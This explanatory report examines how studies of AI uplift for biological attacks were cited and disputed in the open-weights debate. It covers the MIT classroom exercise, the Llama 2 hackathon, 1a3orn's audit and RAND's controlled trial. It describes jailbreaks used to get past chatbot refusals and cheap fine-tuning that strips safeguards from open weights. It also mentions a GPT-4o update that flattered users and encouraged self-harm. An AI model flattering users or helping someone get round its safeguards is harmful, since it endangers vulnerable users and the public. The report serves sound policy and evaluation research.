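# How Evidence on AI Misuse Uplift Has Been Cited and Disputed in the Open-Weights Debate

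## How uplift is measured and why it matters for open weights

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include Meta's Llama models, R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Companies, governments and researchers disagree about whether developers should keep releasing their most capable models in this form. Much of the disagreement is about misuse, especially whether a downloadable model would help someone plan or carry out a biological attack they otherwise couldn't. Since 2023, researchers have tried to measure that help, but there are few studies, and people on opposite sides often cite the same ones.

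### What releasing weights means

A language model uses billions of numbers, called weights, to compute its response to a prompt. These weights are set during training. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send in prompts, while developers of open-weight models publish the weights as a file. People often call open-weight models "open source", but most developers don't release the training code and data, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the narrower term "open-weight".

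Publishing the file lets a hospital run the model on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone, lets researchers study the model's internals, and lets a small company adapt it to a language that larger firms neglect.

A developer cannot take back model weights after releasing them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. A hosting site can delete its own copy, which stops casual users, but anyone who has kept the file can post it elsewhere.

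Safeguards also work differently for open and closed models. The developer of a closed model trains it to refuse dangerous requests, may use a separate filter to catch answers that get through, and can close the account of a customer who keeps trying. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights has no account to lose and can leave the filter off. Removing the trained refusals takes a little more work. The user fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a small set of new examples, until it complies. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models for this purpose. Developers can try to leave dangerous material out of the training data, which is harder to reverse, but results so far are mixed.

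The contrast has limits. People also trick closed models into answering, with prompts known as jailbreaks. And the largest open-weight models need expensive hardware and some skill to run and fine-tune, so Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect misuse of those models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. (The Chinese developer Z.AI, which releases open-weight models, co-wrote that framework.)

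The question of misuse is more pressing for open-weight models. With a closed model, it is reasonable to ask how much help an attacker can get despite the safeguards, and the developer can correct a wrong answer later. With an open-weight model, the developer has to estimate before release what the model can do once the safeguards are removed. We may learn something about a closed model from a trial in which it refuses half the questions, but very little about an open-weight one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by only several months, so findings on closed models matter for open weights too.

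### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much access to a model improves a person's performance on a task, compared with using only the resources they already have. If 20% of people with internet access complete a task, and 40% of people with internet access and a model do, the uplift is 20 percentage points, or a factor of two.

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend the ratio because it allows comparison between tasks with different scoring. If nobody succeeds without the model and somebody succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, and they propose treating that as a warning that the model has given people a new capability. In a small trial, however, an infinite ratio may be due to chance. If the true success rate without the model is 5%, a group of 25 people will produce no successes more than a quarter of the time.

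Marginal risk is the risk a released model adds beyond that from closed models, the internet and other existing tools. The term entered the open-weights debate largely through *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which also proposed a six-part framework for assessing it. Uplift and marginal risk are easily confused, and the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* notes that studies of marginal risk are often called "uplift studies". Uplift concerns one person at one task, but marginal risk concerns society, so it also depends on how many people would attempt an attack, what other obstacles they face and how good the defences are. A trial can find large uplift even though the marginal risk is small, if a later obstacle stops everyone anyway.

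The answer also depends on what the model is compared with. NTIA, the US agency that reviewed open weights for the White House, set three conditions for counting a risk as marginal. The risk had to be greater with open weights than with closed ones. It had to exceed the risk from search engines and other existing technology, including less capable models. And it had to come from future releases, beyond the risk from open-weight models already in circulation. An experiment that compares a model with the internet tests only part of the second condition. Testing whether open release is riskier than closed release would require another group of participants using a closed model with its safeguards on.

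The third condition is the contentious one. If each new model is allowed to be slightly more dangerous than the last, risk can rise a long way without any single release looking unreasonable. Ten releases that each raise the risk by 5% raise it by 63% in total. For this reason, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects using earlier open-weight releases as the only baseline for new ones. The usual remedy is to set a tolerable level of risk first and measure every release against it. NTIA itself added that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to distribute another.

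### The basic experiment

The standard way to measure uplift is a randomized controlled trial, a method borrowed from medicine. Researchers give volunteers the same task and the same amount of time, and randomly assign them to two groups. The control group may use the internet but no model, while the other group may use the internet and the model. Graders then score everyone's work against a fixed scheme, without knowing which group it came from.

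Random assignment makes the groups alike on average. If people chose their own group, the keener or more technically able ones might pick the model, and their success could be mistaken for the model's effect. Graders are not told who used the model, so that their opinion of AI doesn't affect the marks. Participants know whether they are talking to a chatbot, so some of the measured effect may reflect confidence or effort. Vaccaro and colleagues would add a condition in which the model does the task alone, to show whether the human contributes anything beyond copying out the answer.

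Misuse researchers cannot recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals as stand-ins, and they replace the dangerous task with a safer one that calls on similar skills. Most must also pick a single route to the harmful outcome. One of the 16 practitioners interviewed for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule out uplift on others.

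The control group causes trouble of its own. In a drug trial, a patient on the placebo probably has no way of getting the drug. In an uplift trial, a member of the control group can open a chatbot at home that evening. Search engines now also display AI-written answers, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for such evaluations, warns. Both problems tend to make the measured uplift smaller than the true one. The model can shift as well: a provider may change its filters halfway through a study, so that later participants meet refusals that earlier ones did not. (Researchers using downloaded weights at least escape that, because the file stays the same.)

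### Null results and statistical power

In a hypothetical trial with 25 people in each group, the true success rate is 20% with the internet alone and 40% with the model, so the model doubles people's chances. If the results matched these rates exactly, 5 people would succeed in the control group and 10 in the model group.

That result is not statistically significant. Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. Here, chance would do so about 12% of the time. With 5 successes in the control group, the model group would need 12, not 10, for the difference to be significant. The trial has therefore produced a null result, meaning it found no statistically significant difference, even though the model really doubles the success rate.

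Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. With a standard chi-squared test, this trial has a power of about 33%, so it would miss the effect about two times in three. Fisher's exact test, a more cautious method that many researchers prefer for small groups, would detect it less than one time in four. If a quarter of the control group secretly used the model, the expected difference would shrink from 20 points to 15, and power would fall to about 20%.

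A confidence interval gives a better picture than the bare verdict. It is the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. For 5 successes against 10, the conventional 95% interval runs from a 5-point decrease to a 45-point increase. So the data fit a useless model, and they also fit one that more than triples the success rate. Larger groups narrow the range:

| People per group | Chance of detecting the true 20-point difference | Approximate 95% interval if the result matches the truth |
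|---|---|---|
| 25 | 33% | −5 to +45 points |
| 55 | 63% | +3 to +37 points |
| 82 | 80% | +6 to +34 points |
| 134 | 95% | +9 to +31 points |

For comparison, the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants and covered biology, software, medicine and other fields. The second row shows an even split of 110 participants.

How much statistical power a study needs depends on whether missing a real effect or reporting a false one is considered worse. Vaccaro and colleagues ask for at least 95% power because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives more weight to avoiding false positives in a young field and sets the significance threshold for novel claims at 0.5% instead of 5%. Under that rule, the invented trial would detect the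 doubling only about one time in ten. Correcting for multiple comparisons, which means using a stricter threshold when a study runs many tests, involves the same tradeoff. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that there is no objective way to set an optimal study size and favors close observation of how people and models work together, though it acknowledges that larger studies are better, other things being equal.

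### Two opposite mistakes

The first mistake is to treat a null result as proof of safety. Usually this happens gradually, as "we found no significant difference" becomes "the model provides no uplift", and then "the model is safe to release". Professional scientists often misread null results too. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 psychology articles that discussed a non-significant finding and estimated that between 76% and 85% of such articles misread it as no effect. Only 4% to 8% explicitly raised the possibility that the effect existed but the study had missed it.

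Null results can still be informative when a trial is large enough. If a trial with 1,000 people per group found a 20% success rate in both, the confidence interval for the difference would run from roughly −3.5 to +3.5 percentage points, making a claim of large uplift on that task hard to defend. The phrase "no significant difference" would describe both this trial and the 25-person one, so readers can't tell from it how large an effect the data rule out. Researchers who want to argue that an effect is negligible can use an equivalence test, one of the remedies Halsey (2025) recommends in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*. They choose in advance the largest difference they would consider harmless, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. This can require a large sample. If the true success rate were 20% in both groups and the limit were 10 percentage points either way, a trial would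 need about 275 people per group for an 80% chance of passing.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that releasing a model would add to the risk because an expert found its answers to dangerous questions accurate and alarming. The release might add to the risk, but testers can't tell by how much unless they check what the same person could have found in an afternoon with a search engine. Reports of red-teaming, the practice of deliberately provoking a model into harmful output, rarely include such a baseline, as Vaccaro and colleagues complain.

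The claim that "it's all on the internet anyway" does not establish that a model adds no risk. It is an empirical claim, and a doubtful one where the facts are scattered across technical papers and a novice cannot tell the good papers from the bad. A model might help a great deal by sorting them. Testing the claim requires giving people only the internet and measuring how far they get.

### Selective citation and the burden of proof

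Selective citation means citing only the studies, or the parts of a study, that favour one conclusion. It can do lasting damage in policy disputes. *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence* traces how reviews cited trials of fat-controlled diets for people who already had heart disease. Reviews that presented the trials as supporting the diets overwhelmingly cited only supportive data, leaving out the contrary trials instead of disputing them. The other reviews cited much more balanced evidence, which is partly why the two groups reached different conclusions.

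Either side could easily cite the invented trial selectively. An advocate of open release could write that a controlled experiment found no significant difference, while a critic could write that access to the model doubled the success rate. Both statements are accurate, but neither is very informative without the interval from −5 to +45 points, which both omit.

Two people can also report that interval in full and still disagree about what to do. One may think governments should not restrict a useful technology until somebody demonstrates harm. GitHub took roughly this position when it told NTIA that the available evidence did not justify government restrictions. The other may think that, because nobody can recall a released model, the developer should first show that even the upper end of the range is tolerable. They disagree about who bears the burden of proof, which a larger trial could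 narrow but not settle. Readers can check for selective citation by looking at whether a writer mentions the results that count against their position. A writer who reports an inconclusive trial as inconclusive, and then argues for or against release on other grounds, has not cited selectively.

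## 2023: studies without control groups and the policy papers that cited them

Two of the earliest studies in this debate had no control group. Both came from the group of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the MIT Media Lab who is also affiliated with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The studies were exploratory, meaning they looked for possible problems but were not designed to measure how large those problems were. Policy papers soon cited the first study as evidence about what language models can do, and in November 2023 a pseudonymous critic traced the citations to check the evidence behind them.

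### An hour in a classroom

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise in the MIT course Safeguarding the Future. ("Dual-use" research can be used for good or harm.) The instructors asked people with no relevant scientific background to find out whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. Three groups of three or four people took part, none with graduate-level training in the sciences.

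Each group had one hour and one computer with access to GPT-4 (capped at 25 questions), GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and several open-weight models. Participants could also use search engines on their own devices. At the end, each group reported what it had found and how hard it had been to get answers, and the researchers based their paper on those reports.

Between them, the groups obtained the names of four viruses, an outline of how scientists produce such viruses, links to published laboratory methods, and suggestions for someone who lacked the skills to follow those methods. The chatbots answered most questions. Two groups used jailbreaks they found online to get past the occasional refusal. The third phrased its questions as worries about laboratory accidents and met no refusals.

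Soice and colleagues stated their conclusion more strongly in some places than in others. In the body of the paper, they wrote that chatbots "cannot yet" reliably guide a non-expert all the way to a new pandemic, mostly because it is not publicly known which viruses would work. They thought none of the four was an especially likely means of causing a pandemic on purpose. In the abstract, they wrote that the results suggest models "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as they are credibly identified", and in the discussion that the results "demonstrate that artificial intelligence can exacerbate catastrophic biological risks". They proposed outside evaluation of every new model larger than GPT-3, the removal of a small set of dangerous papers from training data, and universal screening of synthetic DNA.

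The exercise lacked the comparison needed to support the sentence containing "demonstrate". Every group had both chatbots and search engines, so nobody knows how much of the same material the students would have found in an hour with search engines alone. Nobody scored the plans. The students had already heard experts talk about deliberate pandemics, which may have helped them ask good questions. The researchers acknowledged most of this in their methods section, where they called the work "a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments".

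The study's evidence about safeguards was stronger. If a developer trains a chatbot to withhold something and a group of non-scientists gets it within the hour, the safeguard has failed, and showing this doesn't require a control group. Three groups are too few to estimate how often safeguards fail, but the argument that developers in 2023 were relying on weak refusals did not require an estimate.

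### Llama 2 with and without its safeguards

Four months later, the same group turned to open weights in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023). They asked what would happen if a developer built a very capable model with near-perfect safeguards and then published its weights. No such model existed, so they simulated one. Because even a poorly safeguarded model will usually refuse someone who says they are a terrorist, the researchers told participants to make their pretended intentions as obvious as possible. They used the resulting refusals to represent how a future model would respond to every dangerous request, however innocently phrased.

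The researchers recruited 17 people around Boston through professional networks, from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. They asked the participants to work out whether someone could obtain a virus that had caused a past pandemic, and chose one that they thought had about a 95% chance of failing to spread today because of existing immunity. Each participant typed questions into two versions of Llama-2-70B, Meta's largest open-weight model at the time. The "Base" version was Meta's own chat model. Outside developers had fine-tuned the "Spicy" version to answer anything, for about $200, and the researchers had trained it further on virology papers for about $20. Renting the computing power to train the original model would have cost an estimated $3 million to $6 million.

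Eleven of the 17 participants stuck closely to the instruction to make only openly malicious requests. Base almost always refused these requests, while Spicy nearly always tried to help. All but one participant called Spicy much more helpful than Base.

The researchers judged participants' progress against a private checklist of the key information for several possible routes, which they had compiled from online sources and scientific publications. No participant collected everything needed for any route in one to three hours, though one came very close. Several learned that the task would be feasible for someone with the right laboratory skills. False answers from the models slowed participants down. One participant remarked that the papers the models cited were often fake, but that the models were a good starting point for a search.

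When participants missed an item on the checklist, the researchers asked Spicy about it themselves, and each time it could supply the answer. They estimated that it could take a user through the easiest route in 30 minutes, if the user could recognise and ignore its mistakes. That condition is demanding. The researchers already had the checklist, and a novice who could reliably tell true answers from false ones would need the model much less.

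Gopal and colleagues drew two conclusions, one much better supported than the other. The better-supported one was that safeguards "can be trivially removed if model weights are released". The hackathon supports this well because it compared Base, which refused requests, with Spicy, a compliant model that had cost $200 to make. The size of the contrast is partly an artefact of the test, though, because a real attacker would lie. The researchers themselves said that Base had the same abilities as Spicy and would reveal them to a user who jailbroke it. In the earlier exercise, polite phrasing had been enough to get answers from chatbots, most of which were closed. So in 2023 the practical gap between open and closed models was probably smaller than the hackathon's refusals suggest. The case for treating open weights differently depended on closed models getting better at refusing, which the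 researchers expected but could not test.

The other conclusion was that "sufficiently capable future models will help malicious actors cause pandemics unless properly safeguarded". This is a forecast. It may well be right, but the experiment gives it little support. Anyone extrapolating from Llama 2 to its successors needs to know how much Llama 2 helped, and without a group using only the internet there is no measurement to extrapolate from. (Academic reviewers who scored the study in 2024 looked at this gap too.)

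None of the 17 attempts succeeded, but this gives sceptics little support, because the conventional 95% interval for the true success rate runs from zero to about 20%. The study also had no control group, so its result isn't a null result in the usual sense.

The researchers anticipated the objection that all the information was already on the internet. They replied that they were not claiming models provide information people could not otherwise get. They argued that models help people judge quickly whether an idea is feasible, by simplifying technical material and collecting it in one place, and that people are more likely to attempt things that look easy. This is a reasonable hypothesis about uplift, and testing it requires a control group, because it predicts that a group with a model should get further in three hours than a group without one.

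They proposed making developers who release weights, or fail to secure them, liable for any catastrophe above a set level of deaths or damage, whoever caused it. Developers would have to carry insurance to cover the cost. They modelled this on the rules for nuclear power plants. They wrote that current models "arguably have not yet crossed the threshold" but that future ones will, and they did not say that Llama 2 was too dangerous to release.

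### How policy papers cited the classroom exercise

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, published the most prominent policy paper of 2023 to argue for limits on open release. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) concluded that for some models likely to arrive soon, the risks of publishing the weights may outweigh the benefits. They cited the classroom exercise twice.

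The first time they cited the study, they wrote that foundation models, meaning large general-purpose models such as GPT-4, "may therefore reduce the human expertise required to carry-out dual-use scientific research". The students in the study had asked chatbots questions for an hour but had carried out no research, and there was no control group to test whether the chatbots reduced the expertise they needed. The word "may" keeps the sentence from being false, but a reader who sees the citation will probably assume that somebody has measured a reduction.

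The second citation is in the recommendations, where Seger and colleagues wrote that models too dangerous to release "may include those that can materially assist development of biological and chemical weapons". They did not say that any particular model belonged in this category. The claim would be just as reasonable without the citation, and the students had not looked at chemical weapons.

Both times, the policy paper cited the exercise alongside Sandbrink's *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), which compares the risks from language models with those from specialised biological design tools. Neither source tested a model against the internet. Sandbrink reported no experiment, and wrote that it "remains an open question" whether current language models teach dual-use topics better than search engines do.

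The mismatch is worse in a widely read survey from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) wrote that systems like ChatGPT are capable of "providing step-by-step instructions about how a person could create" the deadliest known pathogens, and cited the exercise as evidence. But the students in the exercise did not have time to ask for a step-by-step walkthrough. The chatbots pointed them to instructions that scientists had already published, and the researchers behind the exercise wrote "cannot yet". Hendrycks and colleagues explained in a footnote that they had simplified their style for a wide audience, which accounts for the bluntness, but those readers are also the least likely to look up the source.

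They later used the exercise more fairly, when they recommended removing biological data from the training of general-purpose models, much as Soice and colleagues had proposed. Their main recommendation on open weights, that developers should have to show minimal risk of catastrophe before release, concerns the burden of proof and could stand without the exercise.

Other writers went further. The Decoder headlined its news report on the exercise *Chatbots allow people with no lab training to create pandemic viruses*, though nobody had done so. The report also credited the work to "Cambridge and Harvard Universities", when most of the authors worked at MIT, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. A bioethics commentary, *Large Language Models and Biorisk* (2023), said in its abstract that AI assistants "have been shown to significantly reduce barriers to entry", though the first controlled studies in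 this debate appeared in January 2024. A later research proposal, *Enhancing biosecurity with language models*, listed the exercise, an hour of questions with no control group, among evaluations finding that AI "can improve human attempts to plan biological attacks", and set it against studies, including controlled trials, that reported no effect.

### The audit

On 2 November 2023, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn posted a long critique, *Propaganda or Science* (1a3orn, 2023), to LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. 1a3orn took the paper by Seger and colleagues as a sample of the field and followed every citation in it about biological risk.

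1a3orn judged the citations by two principles. The "principle of substitution" calls for evidence that models can or will provide information that people cannot easily get elsewhere. The "blocker principle" calls for evidence that lacking this information is a significant obstacle to making a biological weapon. For example, the main obstacle to building an atomic bomb is probably getting refined uranium, so governments can control uranium without censoring physics textbooks.

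Some of the citations were background on what language models can do in chemistry with tools and prompts into which human experts had built much of their own knowledge. Others were to company documents, and 1a3orn found two clear exaggerations in how the policy paper used them. The policy paper stated that GPT-4 could re-engineer "known harmful biochemical compounds", but 1a3orn could find only a remark in OpenAI's report about compounds "that were publicly available online". The policy paper also described a tester who used GPT-4 to design a new molecule and order it to their house, but it left out that the tester had connected GPT-4 to four specialised tools, including a chemical search service and a synthesis planner, and that the molecule resembled a cancer drug.

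The evidence that 1a3orn took most seriously came from Anthropic. Biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours testing its models, and the company judged that a model without safeguards could speed up a bad actor compared with internet access alone. It called the effect "likely small today" but growing. This was the right comparison, but Anthropic had published no data, and outsiders could not tell whether the experts had spent comparable time searching the internet. 1a3orn called this more than zero evidence, but too little to base policy on.

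That left the scientific papers, and most of the trail from them "ultimately lead[s] back to a single, bad experiment", the classroom exercise. The policy paper cited the exercise directly, along with Sandbrink and a statement from the biosecurity group Helena, both of which also cited the exercise. A reader counting footnotes would mistake one afternoon's work by about ten people for several independent sources. This is the audit's most useful finding, and nobody refuted it in the discussion that followed.

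The substitution principle holds up well because any estimate of marginal risk needs a comparison with existing technology. 1a3orn illustrated this by imagining a world where nobody invented good web search until 2020. Researchers there could take the hackathon paper's answer about ease and convenience, replace "LLMs" with "Google search", and use it to argue against search engines. An argument from convenience therefore applies too broadly unless someone specifies how much convenience the technology offers and how much risk that adds. But the principle can be too strict when used as a yes-or-no test of whether the facts exist elsewhere. As one commenter objected, small inconveniences stop many people, and such a test doesn't account for that.

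The blocker principle is also sound, but the arithmetic is not. 1a3orn suggested that if lack of knowledge makes up 0.1% of the difficulty, a model can remove only 0.1% of it. But an attacker has to get through every stage, so the chances of passing each one multiply. Suppose half of all would-be attackers could form a workable plan, and one in 1,000 of those could carry it out. One in 2,000 would succeed. If a model gave everyone a workable plan, one in 1,000 would succeed. The risk would have doubled, rather than grown by 0.1%, even though planning was by far the easier stage. It would still be small in absolute terms, which may be enough for 1a3orn's argument.

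### Current models and future ones

A co-author of the hackathon paper, speaking personally, replied in the comments that a control group using Google would have made the study substantially more rigorous. The team had discussed including one but decided against it "for various reasons". The co-author agreed that, without a control group, the paper does not show that current open-weight models significantly increase the risk of bioterrorism by non-experts.

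The author stood by the claim about future models, replying that models are useful because they work as cheap experts who can explain an experimental design or interpret a result, and that reading the same facts in a textbook is no substitute. The author asked sceptics whether they would bet on language models having roughly no effect on pharmaceutical or general biology research over the next three to ten years and, if not, why weapons would be different. The author also noted that 1a3orn had counted possible cancer cures among the benefits of open models, and argued that the same understanding of biology might serve both purposes.

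1a3orn answered that language models might speed up laboratory work for everyone, much as Excel does, and that this could be good for the world on balance. 1a3orn also pointed out that most questions a would-be attacker would ask a tutor sound innocent, so a closed model would answer them too. The second point was stronger, because keeping weights closed does little about the danger if it lies in ordinary laboratory advice. Others doubted that advice was the limiting factor. A commenter with a degree in molecular biology thought the practical obstacles were much larger, and that anyone able to follow a model's increasingly complex instructions could probably have found the information without it.

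Other commenters defended the policy paper by pointing to one of its footnotes, where Seger and colleagues had written that "we do not claim that existing models are already too risky". They had made a similar point in their summary. They had also not called for a ban. They recommended risk assessments before release, and other ways of sharing a model when the assessment came out badly. The audit's opening line, which describes the paper as arguing that "we should ban powerful open source LLMs", therefore overstates its target, and so does the repeated talk of "criminalizing" open models. (The hackathon paper proposed liability and insurance. 1a3orn thought compulsory insurance would amount to a ban in practice, which is arguable, but it is a prediction about the policy's effects and should have appeared as one.)

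1a3orn conceded that the audit should have paid more attention to the difference between current and future models, but argued that the policy paper was inconsistent about it. In the footnote, the authors also say that they make no predictions about how risky the next generation will be, but an earlier section calls it "prudent to assume that the next generation of foundation models could exhibit" enough capability for specific extreme risks. The paper's recommendations follow from that assumption, which can be reconciled with the footnote because a precautionary assumption isn't quite a prediction, but its citations on biology give no more reason to expect the danger in the next generation than in the one after that. If the footnote is all that the authors meant, 1a3orn added, their advice amounts to not releasing a model when the risks outweigh the benefits, which nobody disputes.

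Advocates of open weights had some reason to think that the argument was about the models they were already using. One commenter insisted, wrongly, that nobody serious was claiming that current models posed a significant biological risk. Hendrycks and colleagues had described ChatGPT's abilities in the present tense, and another commenter reported that one of the hackathon paper's authors had said that same week that the release of Llama 2 had harmed everyone on Earth.

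A coauthor of the policy paper also replied, and accepted the criticism of the quality of the literature it cited and of how strongly it had put the case. 1a3orn had justified using the paper as a sample of the field partly by linking to policy experts who had praised it. The coauthor made the smaller correction that these experts were coauthors of the paper, most of them saying that they were pleased to have contributed. 1a3orn audited only one policy paper and a new study that happened to appear during the writing, so the critique is good evidence about those papers but weaker evidence about the rest of the field.

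### The revised paper and the funders

1a3orn also accused the hackathon researchers of adding a claim to their paper to escape an objection, without saying how they knew the claim was true. Critics of the first version had objected that the researchers trained Spicy on published virology papers and then blamed the model for containing virology information. The second version, posted on 1 November, added a statement that this training "did not appreciably increase the accuracy or capabilities of the Spicy model", but it gave no comparison of the model before and after the training.

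The critic was right about the missing evidence, since the revised paper contains no such comparison. The researchers thank volunteers for testing earlier models, so they may have had informal grounds for the statement, but readers can't check that. Revising a preprint in response to criticism is normal, and the revision alone is little evidence about anyone's honesty.

The critic also argued, provocatively, that if virology training adds nothing, a developer could leave virology out of a model and release it safely, because nobody could put the knowledge back. That doesn't follow, because Llama 2 may well have learned from much of this literature already, in which case training on it again would make little difference. A model that had never seen it might respond to the same training quite differently.

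The most serious accusation concerned Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker with a long-standing interest in catastrophic risks, which had funded much of the work in this chain of citations. By 1a3orn's count, it had given about $1.4 million to SecureBio, half a million to Helena's parent organisation, $77,000 to Sandbrink, at least $4 million to the Center for AI Safety and at least $5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI. The hackathon paper acknowledges Open Philanthropy's support. 1a3orn suggested that the funder might have wanted to learn the truth and mistakenly paid for studies that could not reveal it, or that it "got what they paid for", meaning citations to support a ban it already favoured.

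Someone who had worked for 18 months at another organisation funded by Open Philanthropy replied that they had never heard of the funder asking for work on a particular topic, with one exception unrelated to biology. They also noted that Open Philanthropy had supported the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. A researcher there had written a paper, which 1a3orn had cited with approval, arguing that product development is a much bigger obstacle to biological weapons than basic knowledge. Another commenter suspected instead that people who worked on AI had trusted headline findings from biosecurity because it was outside their field. 1a3orn then made the ending more tentative and agreed that a less deliberate explanation was reasonable.

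The grants show that these organisations were less independent of one another than their separate names suggest, and readers of the policy papers would have benefited from knowing it. They don't show that anyone ordered a conclusion, since a funder that picks grantees who already share its worries can get a one-sided literature without asking for one. 1a3orn's better argument holds regardless of who funded the studies or why. Neither study could have found that open-weight models add nothing beyond what the internet offers, because neither made that comparison.

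### Evidence too dangerous to publish

A SecureBio employee, who disclosed funding from Open Philanthropy, raised a defence that 1a3orn had not considered. The employee argued that biosecurity researchers often have evidence they believe would be dangerous to share, such as a realistic way for a non-expert to obtain a particular virus. Outsiders who see only the published evidence may therefore find the researchers' confidence baffling. The employee admitted that this secrecy makes errors hard to catch, since researchers can misread evidence that outsiders cannot check.

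The employee then set out the argument for liability as they understood it. Models without safeguards will soon satisfy both of the critic's principles, if they don't already. Developers may be able to stop their finished models from giving harmful answers, but anyone with the weights can easily undo that. Liability would push developers to find safeguards that users can't remove, and to estimate the danger properly before releasing anything. The employee said that only the first step of this argument, which is the one open-weights advocates dispute, relies on information that would be hazardous to publish.

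1a3orn agreed that the problem was real and unfortunate, but thought it raised the standard that such organisations must meet. A group that wants laws passed based on secret information, 1a3orn argued, should be "absolutely above reproach" in its reasoning and funding. It should invite trusted opponents to work with it and pay them for their time, say in advance what evidence would show that models do not add to the risk, and not jump from an experiment to a policy proposal in the same paper. The employee replied that democracies do make laws based on secrets, for example on nuclear weapons, but welcomed the suggestions.

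Secrecy explains some of what is missing from the two studies, but not the lack of a control group. The hackathon team withheld its full chat logs and blanked out most of its diagram of possible routes, and offered to consider requests for further logs from readers with a legitimate interest. That was sensible, though some critics found the blank diagram funny. The researchers already had a private checklist and had scored people against it. For a control group, they could have given the same task to a second group with only a search engine, scored them in the same way, and published just the totals. The author who replied to the audit said the team could still run a control group after publication, because the paper had left out the details.

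## January 2024: RAND's controlled study of attack planning

The first controlled study in this debate came from RAND, an American policy research organisation. In January 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* compared attack plans by teams that had a language model and the internet with plans by teams that had only the internet. It found no statistically significant difference. Unlike the classroom exercise and the hackathon, the study had a control group, but that group had only four teams.

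### Twelve teams, then fifteen

Twelve teams of three people role-played attackers in four scenarios: a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a faction trying to destabilise a region, and a private military company preparing the way for a conventional campaign. Each scenario set out the attackers' aims, target and resources. Three teams worked on each scenario, one with only the internet, one with the internet and a model that the report calls LLM A, and one with the internet and LLM B. Mouton and colleagues assigned the teams at random. They left the models' names out of the report so that single examples would not shape either model's reputation.

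The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per member, so a team of three could spend 240 hours on its plan. Participants in the hackathon had at most three hours. The suggested team was a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone who knew language models. Every team received a short guide to AI assistants that included advice on jailbreaks. Teams could use only English-language sources, and could not use the dark web or printed material. The ban on print may have slightly favoured the teams with language models, because the models had probably learned from textbooks, though many textbooks are also online.

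Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the written plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They first scored the plans separately, then met for two days, heard the reasons for the lowest and highest score on each plan, and scored again. Mouton and colleagues multiplied each plan's biological and operational scores and took the square root to get a "viability" score. This formula penalises uneven plans, because an attack fails if either part fails. For example, a plan that scores 5 and 1 gets 2.2, which is lower than the 3 given to a plan that scores 3 on both. Mouton and colleagues do not say whether the experts knew which teams had used a model. Four of the eight experts came from the two organisations that supplied the participants.

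Three extra teams, all with access to language models, worked on the third scenario. Two had members with operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. RAND added the other, which it called the "black cell", after seeing the regular teams struggle to get useful answers. Its members were skilled at jailbreaking but lacked biological or operational experience.

In total, the study had 15 teams and 45 participants, 27 from RAND and 18 from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy that helped design the study. Later accounts give the number of participants as either 36 or 45. The correct number for the main comparison is 36, because it leaves out the three extra teams. The sample size for that comparison is 12, because each team produced one plan.

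### The scores

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and Model A | Internet and Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Teams with Model A scored 0.12 points higher on average than teams with only the internet (p = 0.87), and teams with Model B scored 0.56 points lower (p = 0.25). Together, the eight teams with models averaged 0.22 points lower than the internet-only teams (p = 0.64). Each p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large by chance alone, and all three are far above the usual 5% threshold.

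None of the plans reached 7, the lowest "satisfactory" score. Mouton and colleagues offered three possible reasons for the lack of a difference: the participants may not have had the expertise to imitate real attackers, the study's design may have held them back, or planning such an attack may be very hard. They acknowledged that the first two could produce a null result even if the models were dangerous.

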